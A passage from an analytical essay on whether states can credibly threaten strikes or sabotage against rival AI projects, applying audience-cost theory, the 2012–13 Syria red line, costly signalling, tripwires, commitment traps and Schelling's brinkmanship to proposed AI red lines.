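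Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, point out that audience cost theory generally deals with threats made during a crisis, not commitments made long before one. But a government would probably declare an AI red line years before anyone crossed it. By then the leader who declared it might have left office, and voters have little reason to punish a successor for breaking someone else's promise. The successor could renew the threat when a crossing looked likely, but would then be choosing whether to risk punishment for not carrying it out.

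### What voters say in experiments

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) provided the first direct evidence that voters dislike empty threats. Tomz told more than a thousand American adults about a country that sent its army to take over a neighbor. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, the president threatened to push the invaders out and then did nothing. The neighbor was conquered in both, so any difference in opinion had to come from the threat. Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher when he had made the threat.

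The penalty grew when the president had gone further before backing down, for example by sending troops, and it was largest among politically active people. When asked why they disapproved, respondents tended to mention the president's inconsistency, damaged credibility or incompetence, much as the theory predicts.

In experiments that Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz published as *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), some respondents read that the president had received new information that made retreat the better policy. According to an early version of the paper that Snyder and Borghard quote, audience costs then "shrink dramatically". The president usually has the best intelligence early in a crisis and can choose what to release, so he will often be able to cite new information as an excuse for backing down.

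Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger pointed out that comparing a president who bluffs with one who stays out doesn't show whether people punish the threat or the failure to carry it out. In *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016) they added a third group, who read about a president who made the threat and carried it out. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 60 percent approve of staying out, 50 percent of threatening and fighting, and 44 percent of threatening and backing down. The total penalty for the bluff is 16 points, as in Tomz's experiment, but 10 of those points are for threatening force at all, which Kertzer and Brutger call a belligerence cost, and only 6 are for inconsistency. They concluded that earlier experiments may have overstated how much people care about inconsistency, and that the balance between the two penalties depends on the audience, with doves more inclined to punish the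 threat itself.

Only the 6 points count toward the strike condition. A president incurs the belligerence cost as soon as he makes the threat, and striking doesn't reverse it. A leader with dovish voters might therefore lose a lot of support by declaring an AI red line and still not be bound by it.

The political damage from backing down also has to be compared with the political damage from going to war. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, criticized Tomz for leaving this out, and ran two large survey experiments that measured presidential approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war. If a president would lose 6 points of approval by backing down and 15 by fighting a war that went badly, a public threat would do little to push him into the war.

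### What leaders did in real crises

Snyder and Borghard searched the crises since 1945 for a clear case, one in which the public opposed force before the threat and then punished the leader for failing to carry it out, but found none. When backing down did hurt leaders, the public had usually wanted a hard line from the start, so it is difficult to tell whether voters were punishing the broken threat or the soft policy.

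They make the same point about a much older case that others had used to support the theory. During the Fashoda crisis of 1898, a confrontation with France over the upper Nile, the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published his government's uncompromising diplomatic letters, and observers thought this had left him unable to back down. But the British public and much of the cabinet were already furious, and the Royal Navy was far stronger than the French. Salisbury would probably have had to stand firm even if he had published nothing.

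They also argue that leaders seldom make the kind of threat the theory needs. In the 1970s, Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing studied twentieth-century crises and found no threat that created a commitment the threatener didn't already have. Leaders warned of "grave consequences" and left the time, place and means open. The clearest exception in Snyder and Borghard's study is Britain's ultimatum to Egypt in the Suez crisis of 1956. Britain later backed down, and in their judgment the public didn't punish the government for it. The prime minister, Anthony Eden, did resign two months later, citing his health, but his party won the next election easily.

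Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012), which covers a dozen crises between great powers. He asked whether a rival gave way because it saw that a democratic leader could no longer back down, and found no evidence that this decided the outcome of any of the crises.

Defenders of the theory reply that historians are looking for evidence in the wrong place. Kenneth Schultz argued that leaders who would be punished severely for bluffing don't bluff, so the cases with the highest audience costs never appear in the record. Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu added that audience costs are a mechanism and so are hard to observe from outcomes. Snyder and Borghard answer that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and that the consequences can then be observed. This is a fair answer, but the leaders who fail to carry out threats may be the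 ones who expected to go unpunished.

*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) estimates audience costs from the record of real disputes, using a model in which leaders take the next dispute into account. In that model, a country accepts a large audience cost for backing down only if it expects the peace that follows to last. A rival that has been allowed to cross one red line will have a stronger AI model within months. Backing down would therefore bring little peace, so a leader might be slower to do it.

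The experiments and the histories conflict less than the debate over them suggests. Tomz varied only the threat and found that people disliked a leader's failure to carry it out. In a real crisis, voters also have opinions about the war, the president's party and gasoline prices, and these usually matter more. The audience cost is probably above zero for most democratic leaders who make a clear threat, but probably too small to lead them into a war they would otherwise avoid.

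### Excuses that a vague AI line provides

A leader who wants to escape a threat can argue that it didn't cover what the rival did. Snyder and Borghard list this as one of several standard escapes, along with promising to act later and claiming that a milder response has already fulfilled the threat. These escapes are easier to use when the red line is vague.

Suppose a president has threatened to strike if a rival begins an intelligence recursion. If intelligence agencies report one, the president can excuse not striking by saying that people still approve the experiments, so the research is not fully autonomous. Let e be the chance that the public accepts this excuse. The expected audience cost of backing down is then (1 − e)A. With A at 25 and the other figures as before, a 20 percent chance that the excuse works lowers the expected cost to 20. If the chance is any higher, the threat is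 no longer believable. The rival can make the same calculation, and it knows how much experts disagree about where the line is.

A leader could also avoid audience costs by citing new information. The Reagan administration threatened Nicaragua when it believed the Soviet Union was shipping MiG fighters there, and dropped the threat after learning that the Soviets were not. Reports about an AI laboratory's internal research would be at least as uncertain as reports about a freighter's cargo, and just as open to revision.

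The public would also struggle to check the excuse. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience costs require a free press, because the public otherwise has no reliable way to learn whether a leader's foreign policy has succeeded or failed. Even a free press would have trouble establishing that a red line had been crossed, because the evidence would be intercepted messages, stolen test results and the word of a spy, and a government that preferred to do nothing could keep all of it classified.

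The escalation ladder offers another way out, because a president who has threatened "consequences" can order a cyberattack and say those were the consequences. Fearon and Tomz instead think that a failed limited use of force makes the leader's later retreat more embarrassing. That seems right for troops and warships, which the public can see, but less convincing for covert sabotage, which voters may never find out about.

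A leader has fewer excuses for not acting if the red line is a number of chips. If a president has said that no unregistered cluster may exceed a certain size, a newspaper can publish a satellite picture of one that does. But a single cluster causes too little of the expected harm to justify a war, so the president would be most firmly bound to the threat that was least worth carrying out.

### Who would punish a leader over a training run?

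Audience costs require an audience, which *Audience, agenda setting, and issue salience in international negotiations* defines as the people and groups who are paying attention to an issue and can punish the government over it. When few people care about the issue, the audience is limited to interest groups and the attentive public. Ordinary voters, who tend to care more about national honor, join only as the issue becomes more prominent. Gibler and Hutchison, in *Territorial Issues, Audience Costs, and the Democratic Peace*, likewise tie audience costs to how much an issue matters to the public, and use territory as their main example.

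A dispute over AI research abroad is very different from one over territory. In a Pew survey of June 2025, half of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, though that share may well have changed since. But a voter can worry about AI in general without having an opinion on whether another country may train a model with 10²⁴ operations. The audience for a broken AI threat would at first be chip makers, cloud companies, investors, defense hawks and people who work on AI risk. Several of these groups could lose a lot in a war over data centers, including their own data centers, and would be more likely to thank a president for backing down than to punish him.

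Wildeford and Delaney describe a norm against bombing data centers but none against training models in them. This affects both sides of the strike condition. It lowers A, because voters who consider the strike outrageous will forgive a president for not ordering it, and it raises C, because those voters and allied governments will object if he does. Both effects are weaker for cyberattacks because, as Delaney notes, states already treat them as normal.

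Delaney counters that ideas about strategy can change fast. Mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s, and within a generation it was official doctrine. An AI system that shut down a hospital network or helped start an epidemic could, within a week, change what people think of frontier training. Governments would then find it easier to threaten a strike and carry one out.

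But it took Hiroshima and then thermonuclear weapons to change people's minds about deterrence. A threat that becomes believable only after a disaster of that kind will come too late to deter the first dangerous project. A change of norms would also affect the decision mostly through V and C. If frightened voters demanded that the government stop a foreign laboratory, a president would have good reason to strike whether or not anyone had declared a red line. Snyder and Borghard's objection to the Fashoda case applies here too, because the public's fear would bind the president and the earlier threat would add little.

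Public threats have another drawback, because the target has an audience too. Wildeford and Delaney expect that an American president who slowed AI development in response to a Chinese threat would be accused of giving in to blackmail. Delaney suggests that the president could avoid this by saying the slowdown was for America's own safety. That explanation works much better if China made its threat in private. A leader who goes public to raise A therefore also makes it politically harder for the rival to comply, which does more harm than good if A hardly rises.

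### Chinese audiences

A Chinese leader doesn't face elections, but other people in the party might be able to remove him. Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that this risk can bind a leader much as elections do. Elites must be able to act together against the leader and must disapprove of backing down, and foreigners must be able to see that he is vulnerable. Her statistics suggested that threats by most kinds of autocracy, including single-party states, were about as effective as threats by democracies, while threats by dictators who had made themselves personally secure were less effective. China had a collective leadership when Weeks wrote. Since then Xi Jinping has abolished the presidency's term limits and removed many senior officials and generals, so on her theory his threats should now be less credible than his predecessors' were.

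In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser found that the standard datasets were full of disputes in which nobody had made a real threat. They compiled their own list of threats and found no relation between a country's type of government and the success of its threats. If they are right, democracy gives American leaders no particular advantage over Chinese leaders in making threats.

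In experiments by Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe (2019), Chinese citizens rated their government's performance in territorial and maritime disputes. They disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force, so Beijing may face something like an audience cost. But they approved of bluster, Weiss and Dafoe's term for vague threats that the government never carried out. *Can China Back Down?* (2018), by Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston, used experiments to test ways for the government to retreat after threatening force over disputed islands. Justifications such as China's peaceful character or the economic cost of war reduced the public's disapproval. These results come from disputes over islands that Chinese schools teach children to regard as Chinese soil. Foreign training runs would presumably arouse weaker feelings, and a government that controls the media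 can more easily keep the public from hearing about them.

The finding about bluster may help explain China's many unfulfilled "final warnings". From 1958 China issued hundreds of "serious warnings" to the United States about ships and aircraft near its coast, and "China's final warning" became a Russian joke. If a vague warning pleases the public, and the public doesn't punish the government for backing away from it, A for such warnings is zero or even negative. The government can then issue one whether or not it intends to act, so Washington can't infer its intentions from the warning.

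Some Chinese warnings are still sincere. In October 1950 Premier Zhou Enlai told the Indian ambassador that China would intervene in Korea if American troops crossed the 38th parallel. American officials thought he was bluffing. The troops crossed, and China sent an army. Zhou's threat was sincere even though he made it in private, where it could create no audience cost. A private Chinese message about an American AI project might be more serious than a public one.

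Snyder and Borghard point out that audience costs can make a threat credible only if the target understands the threatener's domestic politics and expects it to be decisive. Psychologists have found that people tend to see an opponent as more unified than it is, and as acting from character more than from pressure. The Global Times commentary fits this tendency, since it stressed how close CNAS was to official Washington. A Chinese official who sees American hostility as constant is unlikely to consider whether the president would lose four points of approval by backing down.

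### Obama's red line in Syria

On August 20, 2012, during the second year of Syria's civil war, a reporter asked President Obama about the country's chemical weapons. Obama replied that "a red line for us" would be seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", and that this would change his calculus. He didn't say what quantity would cross the line or how he would respond.

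The vagueness helped Obama within months. In April 2013 the White House said that American intelligence agencies believed, "with varying degrees of confidence", that Syria had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale. In June it expressed high confidence and estimated that 100 to 150 people had died. Obama responded by increasing aid to the rebels, and there was little public outcry.

On August 21, 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, in the suburbs of Damascus. The American government put the dead at 1,429, while British intelligence counted at least 350. Obama prepared to strike. On August 29 the British House of Commons voted against taking part, and two days later Obama said he had decided on military action but would first ask Congress to authorize it. In Stockholm on September 4 he said, "I didn't set a red line. The world set a red line," referring to the treaty that bans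 chemical weapons. He added that his credibility was not at stake.

Audience cost theory implies that voters should have pressed Obama to enforce his red line on Syria's chemical weapons. But in a Pew poll in early September 2013, 63 percent of Americans opposed airstrikes and 28 percent supported them, even though Obama had drawn the line himself and videos of dead children had been online since the day of the attack. A forbidden training run would produce no such images, so voters might press a leader even less to respond to one.

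Congress never held a final vote. On September 9 Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and by the end of the month Syria had agreed and the UN Security Council had endorsed the plan. International inspectors oversaw the removal of about 1,300 tons of chemicals by June 2014. In another Pew poll, 67 percent of Americans approved of Obama's decision to delay the strikes and try diplomacy. His approval rating hardly moved. The public had opposed force, and most voters were relieved when the president didn't carry out his threat, as Snyder and Borghard would have predicted two years earlier.

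The deal gave Obama something to show for backing down, so the case is not a pure test of audience costs. The deal probably also removed more of the chemical threat than the strikes would have. The planned attack was small, and bombing stores of nerve agent could have released it over nearby towns. In the model's terms, the strikes had a low p, and diplomacy offered a higher p with fewer drawbacks.

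Obama's decision to turn to Congress hurt him more among officials and allies than among voters. France had been ready to attack that weekend. Chuck Hagel, his defense secretary at the time, later said it had hurt the credibility of the president's word. Other critics said it encouraged Russia to seize Crimea six months later. Obama rejected this in a 2016 interview with *The Atlantic*, noting that Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008 when his predecessor had over 100,000 troops in Iraq. He said that proving you are willing to bomb someone is about the worst reason to use force.

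Press's theory supports Obama on this point. Russia cared far more about Ukraine than the United States did, and its leaders could know that without the example of Syria. Nobody has produced a Russian document that settles the matter. Syria also gave up most of its declared stockpile after Obama had turned to a reluctant Congress, which counts against the critics. Russia and Syria evidently still thought an attack was possible, and when a government loses fairly little by giving way, even a modest chance of attack may be enough to persuade it. A government would find it much harder to give up an AI laboratory close to superintelligence than a stock of sarin.

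Syria had kept some of its chemicals, or made more. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. President Donald Trump, who had urged Obama in 2013 not to attack Syria, had made no threat about chemical weapons there. Three days after the sarin attack, he fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase it had come from.

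## Costly signals and commitment devices

Obama gave up nothing when he made his remark about a red line in Syria. A president who had privately ruled out an attack could have used the same words, so Syria's government learned little from them. It could learn more from Trump's 59 cruise missiles, because a president unwilling to use force wouldn't have fired them.

Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2004) explains why better wording doesn't make a threat credible. If some statement reliably convinced opponents, leaders with no intention of fighting would make it too, and opponents would stop believing it. A think-tank report such as CNAS's is an even weaker signal, since its authors can't order a strike. A signal is informative only if a bluffer would find it too costly to copy.

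Robert Trager, in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that a threat can be informative even if it consists only of words. A threat changes how the other state sees the threatener, which is dangerous, so a government that accepts this danger probably cares about the issue. But in his model some wars begin because a resolved state decides not to reveal its resolve. This could easily happen with AI. If China threatened American data centers, the United States might bury or disperse them, which would lower p, the share of the harm that a strike removes. A government that intends to strike needs a high p, so it has a reason to keep quiet that a bluffer does not.

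### Sinking costs and tying hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A leader sinks costs by paying for something up front, such as mobilizing troops, whatever happens next. A leader ties his hands by creating a penalty that he suffers only if the rival challenges him and he backs down. Audience costs are the standard example of such a penalty. In the strike condition, pV + A ≥ C, tying hands raises A. A pure sunk cost doesn't appear in the condition, because the money is gone whether or not the leader strikes, so it can only change the rival's estimate of s, the chance of a strike.

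The three leaders from the previous section show the difference. The resolved leader expects 160 units of harm from the rival's project, the wavering leader 100 and the bluffing leader 40. Each would lose 70 by striking and would prevent half the harm. Suppose a leader can spend 50 on a military parade that is useless in war but will make the rival hold back. The bluffing leader won't hold the parade, because it would save him only 40. The wavering leader will, because it would save him 100, even though he wouldn't strike if the rival went ahead. To prove that he is resolved, a leader therefore has to spend more than 100. The resolved leader would be willing to spend up to 150, which is what he would lose if the rival crossed the line and he attacked.

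The resolved leader loses much less by tying his hands than by sinking costs, since he never incurs A, but tying hands can draw the wavering leader into a war he would otherwise have avoided. Fearon's model shows the same two effects. Leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but run a greater risk of war.

Fearon also found that leaders in the model never bluff with either kind of signal. A leader who sends a smaller signal than a resolved leader would reveals that he lacks resolve, so he does better to send none. Fearon considered it a puzzle that leaders in real crises sometimes bluff despite this reasoning.

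### Testing signals on people

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) adds two kinds of cost to Fearon's. Installment costs are paid later, whatever happens, like the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs are paid up front, but the threatener recovers part of them by carrying out the threat. For example, a government that stockpiles bombs in peacetime has fewer to buy if it goes to war.

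In December 2017 Quek tested all four on 1,707 American adults recruited online. They read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory. Each participant was told about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). These were the average ratings:

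| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost (2) | High cost (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High costs made threats more believable than costless ones for every type of cost except installment costs, where the difference could easily be due to chance. Low reducible costs also helped, but low costs of the other types did not, which fits Fearon's point about half-hearted signals.

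The threats with no cost attached were the same in substance, yet their ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording of the question therefore changed ratings by up to 1.34 points, while a high tied-hands cost added only 0.46. Quek assigned people to the cost levels at random, so comparisons within a row are sound, but comparisons down a column mean little.

In earlier experiments, published in 2016, Quek had people play a game in which senders could pay to back up a threat. Senders with more at stake paid more often, as the theory predicts, but receivers were just as likely to give way without the payment. About half gave way to a threat that had cost nothing. Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon used survey questions instead of a game, and found in 2018 that sinking costs and tying hands both made threats more believable. Their participants included members of Israel's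 parliament. Foreign intelligence analysts would have more information than any of these participants and more reason to study it, but a government shouldn't assume that its rival will notice or understand an expensive gesture.

### Visible preparations for a strike

A state that wanted its threat believed could station bombers within range, stockpile suitable munitions and rehearse on a full-size model of a data center. It could also prepare for retaliation by storing spare transformers and spreading its own AI chips across more sites. Rehearsals raise p, while stockpiles and protection lower C. If together they reduce C from 70 to 50, the usual strike is just worth making even if backing down carried no penalty, because it prevents 50 units of harm.

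During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the naval base at Guantanamo Bay. Soviet military intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. According to the history that Quek cites, Khrushchev received this report shortly before he wrote to propose a peaceful settlement. But he also received news that American forces had gone on higher alert and a journalist's tip that an attack on Cuba was near, so the hospital report may not have influenced him much.

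A rival will see preparations for a strike on its AI project and may harden its sites. It may also think the preparations are meant for a war over Taiwan. Cyberweapons are hard to display because the owner of a data center can repair a weakness once someone has demonstrated it. A red line might stand for ten years, and the threatener would have to maintain its strike forces throughout. That is an installment cost, the kind that impressed Quek's participants least.

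Mobilization sinks costs because the money is spent at once, and it ties hands because it improves the chances of victory. In Slantchev's model, two opponents can each build up enough force to be willing to fight but not enough to make the other give way. They then go to war even though each knows exactly what the other will do.

### Tripwires

The American soldiers in West Berlin during the Cold War were far too few to stop a Soviet attack. Schelling argued that they were useful because their deaths would have made it very hard for a president to stay out of the war. Strategists call such a force a tripwire, and it works by raising A.

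An AI project is usually inside the rival's own borders, where the threatener can't station troops. The closest substitute would be treaty inspectors living at the largest data centers. A government that wanted to cross the line unobserved would have to expel or detain them, which would be both a public affront and an obvious warning, so d would rise too.

But people at the site also raise C, because a strike could kill them. In May 1995, after NATO bombed an ammunition depot in Bosnia, Bosnian Serb forces took hundreds of UN peacekeepers hostage and chained some of them to likely targets. NATO then held off on large-scale bombing until the end of August.

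Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, doubts that governments use tripwires to bind themselves. He argues that Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy sent troops to Europe for other reasons, and that rivals often don't believe a few deaths would force a country into war. The presence of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet in Bahrain didn't protect Amazon's data center there from Iran in March 2026, though Iran and the United States were already in conflict by then.

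### Automatic responses

In his first essay on the subject, in 1956, Schelling advised leaving "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion" in carrying out a threat. He later advised Stanley Kubrick on *Dr. Strangelove*, the 1964 film about a doomsday machine that responds to an attack automatically. To enforce a red line on AI, a government could program missiles to launch when sensors reported a forbidden training run, or order a commander to strike without seeking further approval. Nobody would then weigh pV + A against C, so s would be close to 1.

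The danger of an automatic system is that it would also act on false alarms. In the earlier example, 95 of every 135 alarms were false, and in each of those cases the threatener would lose 70 or more by bombing a rival that had obeyed. A rival that expected such mistakes would have less reason to obey. It might also suspect that the system had an off switch.

Reiter finds that no state has given a computer the power to start a war, not even the Soviet Union with Perimeter, the system people often compare to a doomsday machine. He thinks leaders value being able to stay out of the wrong war more than credibility, so they prefer sinking costs to tying their hands. If he is right, a rival should be skeptical of any government that claims to have given up the choice of whether to fight.

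Governments sometimes automate milder penalties. A 1994 American law required the president to impose sanctions on any country outside the five recognized nuclear powers that tested a nuclear weapon. India and Pakistan both tested in May 1998 anyway, and President Bill Clinton imposed the sanctions. The law bound the president, but Congress could still change it, and by July it had exempted farm exports. In October it let him waive most of the remaining sanctions.

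### A treaty duty to act

States that want to limit AI could sign a treaty obliging them to act against anyone who crosses the red line. A member that did nothing would break a promise to its partners, so backing down would do it more harm. If the members struck together, they would also share the operation and the blame, which might make striking less burdensome for each of them. Such a duty would go further than the MIRI team's draft treaty, which allows force in extreme circumstances but doesn't require it.

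According to Reiter, every alliance treaty since 1945, including NATO's, has wording that lets members stay out of a war without clearly breaking their word. Governments that want to bind themselves more tightly add spoken promises, but cautiously. He treats as an exception President Lyndon Johnson's belief in 1964 that an alliance obliged the United States to defend South Vietnam. The countries with the most to lose from a war over data centers would probably insist on the same freedom to stay out in an AI treaty.

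A strict duty would still require members to agree that a rival had crossed the line. If five governments must all agree, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of accepting the evidence, the chance of action is only 59 percent. A member whose own companies rent space in the suspect data center may be especially hard to convince.

### Sabotage as a first step

A state could also start with limited sabotage, such as corrupting one training run. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that when other communication fails, "early escalations themselves act as a message that a line has been crossed." The sabotage is partly a sunk cost, since the attacker uses up secret access and risks retaliation. It also shows that the attacker can reach the target, so the rival may raise its estimate of p. But if the rival then closes the security gap and the actual p falls from 0.5 to 0.4, a later strike gains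 the threatener only 65 against a cost of 70, which makes the next threat less believable. A limited attack can also start a larger conflict.

Covert sabotage is a poor public signal because the state responsible stays hidden. Voters can't punish a leader for abandoning a threat they have never heard of. In *Covert Communication* (2017), Austin Carson and Keren Yarhi-Milo argue that a rival government may still get the message, because its intelligence services often find out what the public doesn't, and because it can see that the operation was expensive and risky. But Iran took more than a year to realize that someone was sabotaging its centrifuges at Natanz, and learned nothing about anyone's resolve in that time.

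The victim also has to know what to stop doing. If a laboratory discovers that someone has corrupted its training data, it could blame a competitor, a thief or a government that objects to automated research. It may expect more attacks without knowing which work it has to stop to avoid them. The saboteur could explain the attack through a private diplomatic channel, which would also let the rival back down without public embarrassment.

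### The commitment trap

In March 1996 the American defense secretary, William Perry, said that the response to a chemical attack on the United States would be "absolutely overwhelming" and "devastating", without giving details. Scott Sagan (2000), in *The Commitment Trap*, accepted that hints of nuclear retaliation might make such attacks less likely, but objected that if one happened anyway, the president might feel compelled to use nuclear weapons because of the earlier threat. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Putin's Nuclear Threats and the Commitment Trap* applies the argument to Ukraine. If President Biden had threatened nuclear retaliation and Russia had used a nuclear weapon anyway, he would have had to respond in kind or lose the ability to make credible threats.

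For the wavering leader, the trap raises the loss from a crossing from 100 units to 120. Suppose the rival would cross half the time without a threat, so the leader would lose 50 on average by keeping quiet. Threatening is then worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of a crossing below about 42 percent.

An uncertain AI threshold makes the trap more dangerous. Nobody doubted that rockets had hit Ghouta, but a leader might learn of an intelligence recursion only from an alarm with a 30 percent chance of being right. Striking would then prevent only 15 units of harm on average. With A at 25, the total is 40, so he holds back. If he has tied his hands so firmly that A is 60, the total is 75, and he bombs the project even though the alarm is probably false. Raising A makes the threat more credible when the evidence is doubtful, but it also makes him more likely to strike on a false alarm.

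A red line may also become outdated. Suppose better defenses reduce the harm from a forbidden system from 100 units to 40. A strike would then prevent only 20 units of harm, but if the penalty for backing down (A) is 60, the leader still attacks. The leader could withdraw the threat first, but its supporters might call that backing down.

Leaders sometimes escape such traps. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush wrote to Saddam Hussein that Iraq would pay "a terrible price" if it used chemical or biological weapons, backed terrorism or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. Iraq set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells. Bush continued the war he was already fighting and didn't use nuclear weapons, which he had privately ruled out. He had never said what the price would be, so he had little to take back. The more exact and binding a threat to bomb AI projects is, the harder it would be to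 back down from.

### Assurance

A threat to punish a rival that crosses the line includes a promise to leave it alone if it doesn't. Assurance means making that promise believable. False alarms weaken it, and so does a threatener that races ahead while its rival holds back. Let R be how much worse off the rival ends up if it shows restraint. The restraint condition becomes

ds(pG + L) + K > G + R.

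In the original example (G = 100, K = 10, d = 0.6, p = 0.5 and s = 1), deterring the rival took 100 units of added damage. This rises to 150 if R is 30 and to 200 if R is 60. A rival that expects to end up under the threatener's control if it holds back may prefer to risk being bombed.

This is a problem for any country that wants both to win the race and to police it. The strategy behind MAIM combines deterrence with competitiveness, which Mazarr summarizes as making sure that others don't reach superintelligence first. Tying the threat to intelligence recursion helps, because both sides can continue with safer methods, but R stays low only if the country making the threat keeps its own laboratories from crossing the same line. A Chinese official who read Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads would have reason to doubt that American laboratories were doing so.

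If Fearon is right, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that AGI won't undo nuclear deterrence, R may be lower than governments fear. China could fall behind in AI without expecting conquest if it trusted its nuclear forces to keep protecting it from invasion and extortion. Fearon notes that American missile defense and withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty seem to have contributed to Russia's work on new delivery systems, including a nuclear-powered torpedo. An American government that wanted China to hold back on AI would therefore do better not to threaten China's ability to retaliate. That ability also limits what commitment devices can achieve, because a government that ties its own hands doesn't stop a nuclear power from raising the nuclear risk in reply.

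Assurances may also need stronger signals than threats do. *Quick on the Draw* (Kim 2022) reports a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans. Respondents took the mobilization of a small part of a foreign army as credible evidence of hostility, but didn't see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. If officials react similarly, a government that moves bombers toward a rival and later withdraws them will still seem more hostile to that rival than it did before.

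Mazarr proposes that the United States and China first reassure each other by formally committing not to preempt each other's AI progress, and that Washington make this official doctrine. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough, but thinks the pledges could support further steps, such as cooperation against terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. His wider strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, adds better intelligence on foreign AI programs, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and protection against AI-enabled attacks.

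Unlike a threat, a pledge not to strike commits a state to restraint, because breaking it adds to C. With V at 100 and C at 70, a government that has made no threat wouldn't strike anyway, so the pledge is easy to keep. If V rises to 160, a strike prevents 80, and the pledge holds only if breaking it adds more than 10 to C. Mazarr expects AI to advance too gradually for either country to face such a temptation. If he is wrong, protecting the data centers would do more to prevent a strike than the pledge would, since it lowers p.

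Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the threat of sabotage under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to make states accept inspections. Mazarr's pledges remove that pressure and include no penalty for a state that breaks its other promises. But MAIM's threat also gives states a reason to keep inspectors out, because what inspectors learn about a data center would help someone bomb it.

A conditional pledge might combine the two, with each state promising not to attack sites that inspectors can visit but making no promise about hidden ones. A rival with nothing to hide would then make its sites safer by opening them to inspectors, if it believed that hidden sites were in danger. Between the United States and China, the threat to hidden sites would raise all the doubts about whether either state would strike a nuclear power.

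In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and every January 1 since 1992 they have exchanged lists of those facilities with their coordinates. The exchanges continued after the two countries fought in Kashmir in 1999, and there is no confirmed attack on a listed site. The pledge may not have been hard to keep, since each country could have retaliated against the other's facilities.

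## Threats that raise the risk of war instead of promising a strike

When India and Pakistan fought in Kashmir in 1999, neither government would have chosen to fight a nuclear war for a few Himalayan ridges, but both had reason to fear one. A local commander might have escalated too far, or a radar crew might have mistaken a conventional attack for a nuclear one. The economist Thomas Schelling based a theory of threats on this kind of fear. A state that would never choose a ruinous war can still take a step that might lead to one, and its rival may back down to end the danger.

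In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) called a threat that raises the risk of war, instead of promising a strike, a threat that leaves something to chance. The idea applies directly to threats against nuclear powers. In an earlier example, a 5 percent risk of nuclear war raised the expected harm of a strike to the threatener from 70 to 170, so it preferred to back down. But the war would also harm the rival, so the threatener gains an advantage if it can find a step with a smaller risk of war that it can tolerate and the rival can't.

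### Rocking the boat

Schelling imagined two people in a rowing boat, one of whom refuses to row. He won't believe the other's threat to tip the boat over and drown them both, but if the other starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over, he has a reason to pick up the oars. The danger has to be real, so a government can't just announce that it was 2 percent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 percent ready today. It has to do something that leaves everyone less sure of keeping control, such as sending more troops or bringing in new weapons.

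The risk of war comes from things neither side fully controls. Schelling mentions false alarms, mechanical failures, misread intentions and officers acting on delegated authority. Even a calm government can't predict all its own decisions in a crisis, since they may depend on who is in the room. He describes the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper toward the bottom, where nobody knows exactly how likely they are to slip with the next step. In brinkmanship, a government walks onto this slope roped to its adversary, so a fall by either would drag down both.

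A bluff creates no risk of war, so nothing happens when the rival ignores it. An automatic response, like the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, makes war certain once the rival crosses the line. Schelling imagined a box that spins a roulette wheel once a day until the rival complies, and starts a war if the wrong number comes up. The box is also automatic, but the chance of war on any given day is low enough that a country could bear to switch it on.

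Vagueness alone doesn't make a threat credible. If the enemy is unsure only about what the threatener will decide, it will probably guess that the threatener would rather not fight. Schelling thought that keeping an enemy guessing works when the threatener itself can't be sure of staying out of a war. This uncertainty is different from vagueness about where the red line lies.

A threat that raises the risk of war can remain credible after a rival ignores it. If the rival continues its project for a month and no war breaks out, it has learned little about the risk in the next month, just as a person who survives one round of Russian roulette has no reason to think the second is safer. The rival would learn much more if a leader promised a strike and then didn't order it.

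### How much risk is enough

Suppose that if the rival's project succeeds, the rival gains 100 and the threatener loses 100. In a war, theријval loses a further 3,000 and the threatener a further 1,000. If the rival continues, war breaks out with probability r, and if it stops, there is no risk of war. The rival's expected gain from continuing is 100 − 3,000r, so it stops when r exceeds about 3.3 percent.

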